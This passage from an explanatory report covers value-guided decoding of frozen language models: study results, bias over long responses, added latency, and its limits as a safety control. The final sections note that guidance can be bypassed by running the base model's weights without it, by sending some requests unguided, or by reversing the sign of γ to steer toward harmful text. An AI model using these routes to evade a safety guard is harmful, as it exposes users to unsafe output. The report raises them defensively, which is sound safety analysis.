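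Recent studies may still use older models. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Stable Value Alignment*, attached a separate safety module to four frozen models: GPT-2, Qwen2-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. Averaging results over three random seeds, they report that the module generally reduced harmful scores by over 70 percent while keeping the text fluent. The module inserts extra internal tokens for the base model to attend to instead of adjusting next-token probabilities, so the result supports external guidance of frozen models in general more than it supports value-guided decoding.

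None of these three studies tested a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer. Zhou and colleagues used Q♯ to improve the mathematical accuracy of 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, which were not built to reason at such length. Their result makes it plausible that guidance could help a reasoning model, but the size of any benefit is unknown.

Long responses are one reason for caution, because a small, consistent bias in a value model adds up with every token. Its total effect on a response of 12,800 tokens would be about a hundred times its effect on one of 128, and about ten times as large relative to normal variation. It is also unclear what a value model for tone or humour should predict in the middle of a calculation. An operator could guide only the final answer, but the reasoning may already have determined its content.

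The combining rule works the same way for a stronger base model, but the best γ, the size of the gain and the point at which quality falls all have to be measured again. Guidance may also improve a stronger model less, particularly if the reward model is worse at recognising a good answer than the base model is at writing one.

### Limits as a means of control

Token-level guidance requires access to the base model's next-token probabilities, or at least those of the most likely tokens. An operator without that access can instead choose between blocks, which requires only sampling continuations of a given text, or use best-of-N, which requires only finished replies.

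Guidance also slows generation. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, many token-level methods must query the reward model for every candidate token at every step. Even a head that scores the whole vocabulary at once adds a noticeable delay. If the guidance model and the base model each take 10 milliseconds per token and run one after the other, a 1,000-token reply takes 20 seconds instead of 10. Running them at the same time on separate hardware removes most of the delay but doesn't reduce the computation.

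Guidance does not change the base model's dispositions. In Liu, Li and colleagues' safety experiment, about one in seven responses from the uncensored Llama 3 was still unsafe with the better of the two value models. Turning guidance off would return the model to its original rate of unsafe responses.

Guidance affects only the outputs it is applied to, so if an application sends some requests directly to the base model, for example to summarise a document or call a tool, those outputs are unguided. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the base model without the guidance model. They can also reverse the sign of γ, which makes a value model for harmlessness guide the base model towards harmful text.

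Guidance is better suited to adjusting style and balancing legitimate preferences than to serving as the only safeguard against serious harm. Mudgal and colleagues observed inconsistent behaviour when they used alignment techniques to improve safety, and they advise extreme caution in this use. An operator who uses guidance for safety should test it against people trying to defeat it and decide in advance whether the system stops or continues unguided if the guidance model fails.
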